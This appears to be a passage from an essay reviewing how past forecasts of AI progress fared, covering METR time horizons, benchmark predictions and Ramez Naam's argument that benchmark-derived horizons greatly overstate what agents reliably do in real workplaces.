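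Ajeya Cotra was among the forecasters who underestimated progress. In January she predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100. The new guess looks about right, since a doubling time of 3.6 months, starting from 12 hours in February, gives roughly 96 hours by the end of December.

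Several forecasts from 2025 were too optimistic. Greenblatt saw reasonably strong arguments that the best agents might have an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but later reported that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual. Some forecasts for established benchmarks were also too high.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
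| Ho: original OSWorld score, end of 2025 | over 85% | Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% by August |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Most forecasters: METR's 80% software horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| Cotra: METR's 50% software horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about a working week by November |

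Ho's forecast, the only one in the table about computer use, was too optimistic by about half a year. One case proves little, but it means that errors in coding forecasts are a poor guide to forecasts about general-purpose agents.

Forecasters most underestimated AI's progress on work that a computer can check. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Forecasters did much better on measures closer to ordinary life. Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The forecast for AI-assisted work was also too low, but only by a factor of 1.4. That forecast covers work people do with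 AI's help rather than work they could leave AI to do unattended.

The record of scored predictions is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in software and maths. It is a weaker reason to expect personal agents to become dependable early, because almost none of those predictions covered how dependable they would be.

### Naam's challenge

Ramez Naam argues that the optimistic forecasts start from the wrong numbers. Many extend METR's horizons, often by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into an estimated horizon. Naam compared these estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the jobs their staff give to AI. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's.

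A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, forecasts based on METR's scale would predict each level about 20 months too early. That would be a problem, but it wouldn't invalidate the forecasts. Naam's more serious claim is that the difference is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

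OpenAI's published success rates also imply slow progress, with its 80% horizon rising only from about 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, a doubling time of more than a year and a half. At that rate, reaching a full working day at 80% success would take about eight years, compared with about 20 months if the horizon doubled every four months. The 50% horizon grew much faster, doubling about every five months, so the forecasts differ from workplace results mainly at high reliability. Seven months of data from one company can't establish a trend, especially since its researchers were also giving the agents harder jobs.

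Naam lists three objections to his comparison.

- **The index may be a poor measure.** The conversion could exaggerate horizons, but METR's own figures also leave a large difference. Its 80% horizon reached three hours in April, which is already 15 times the estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's more recent internal work.
- **Anthropic may be far ahead.** This could matter when Naam compares OpenAI's data with the best model from any company, where the ratio is 133. It can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares estimates for the same models. Anthropic would also need a lead of about 20 months over OpenAI to make up a 33-fold difference, yet the two companies' newest models are practically tied on Agents' Last Exam.
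- **Some real tasks may be impossible.** This has more force. If 20% of the requests at OpenAI were impossible, its agents' 80% horizon on the others would be about 44 minutes instead of 16. The 33-fold difference would shrink to about 12-fold.

Much of the remaining difference could arise because METR times people who are new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project and works five times as fast, the difference falls from 12-fold to between two- and threefold. This explanation would not make the agents any more useful, since that researcher would still save only the shorter time.

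Naam is therefore right that METR's horizons are a bad guide to what someone can safely delegate, and none of the three objections undermines his criticism of how long those horizons are. His case that real-world progress is much slower is weaker. The next few rounds of company data will test it, particularly if they include success rates for jobs of under an hour, because the 80% horizon of 16 minutes is currently only an extrapolation.

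His point also affects the dates for general-purpose agents, because their starting horizon comes from a benchmark. OSWorld 2.0 includes some of the messiness of ordinary work, so the correction should be smaller than 33-fold, but nobody has measured it. If the horizon on real errands were a tenth as long as on the benchmark, every date in the earlier table would be 13 months later if horizons double every four months, and nearly two years later if they double every seven. Agents would then reach 95% reliability on hour-long errands in the autumn of 2029 at the faster rate, or in the autumn of 2031 at the slower one.
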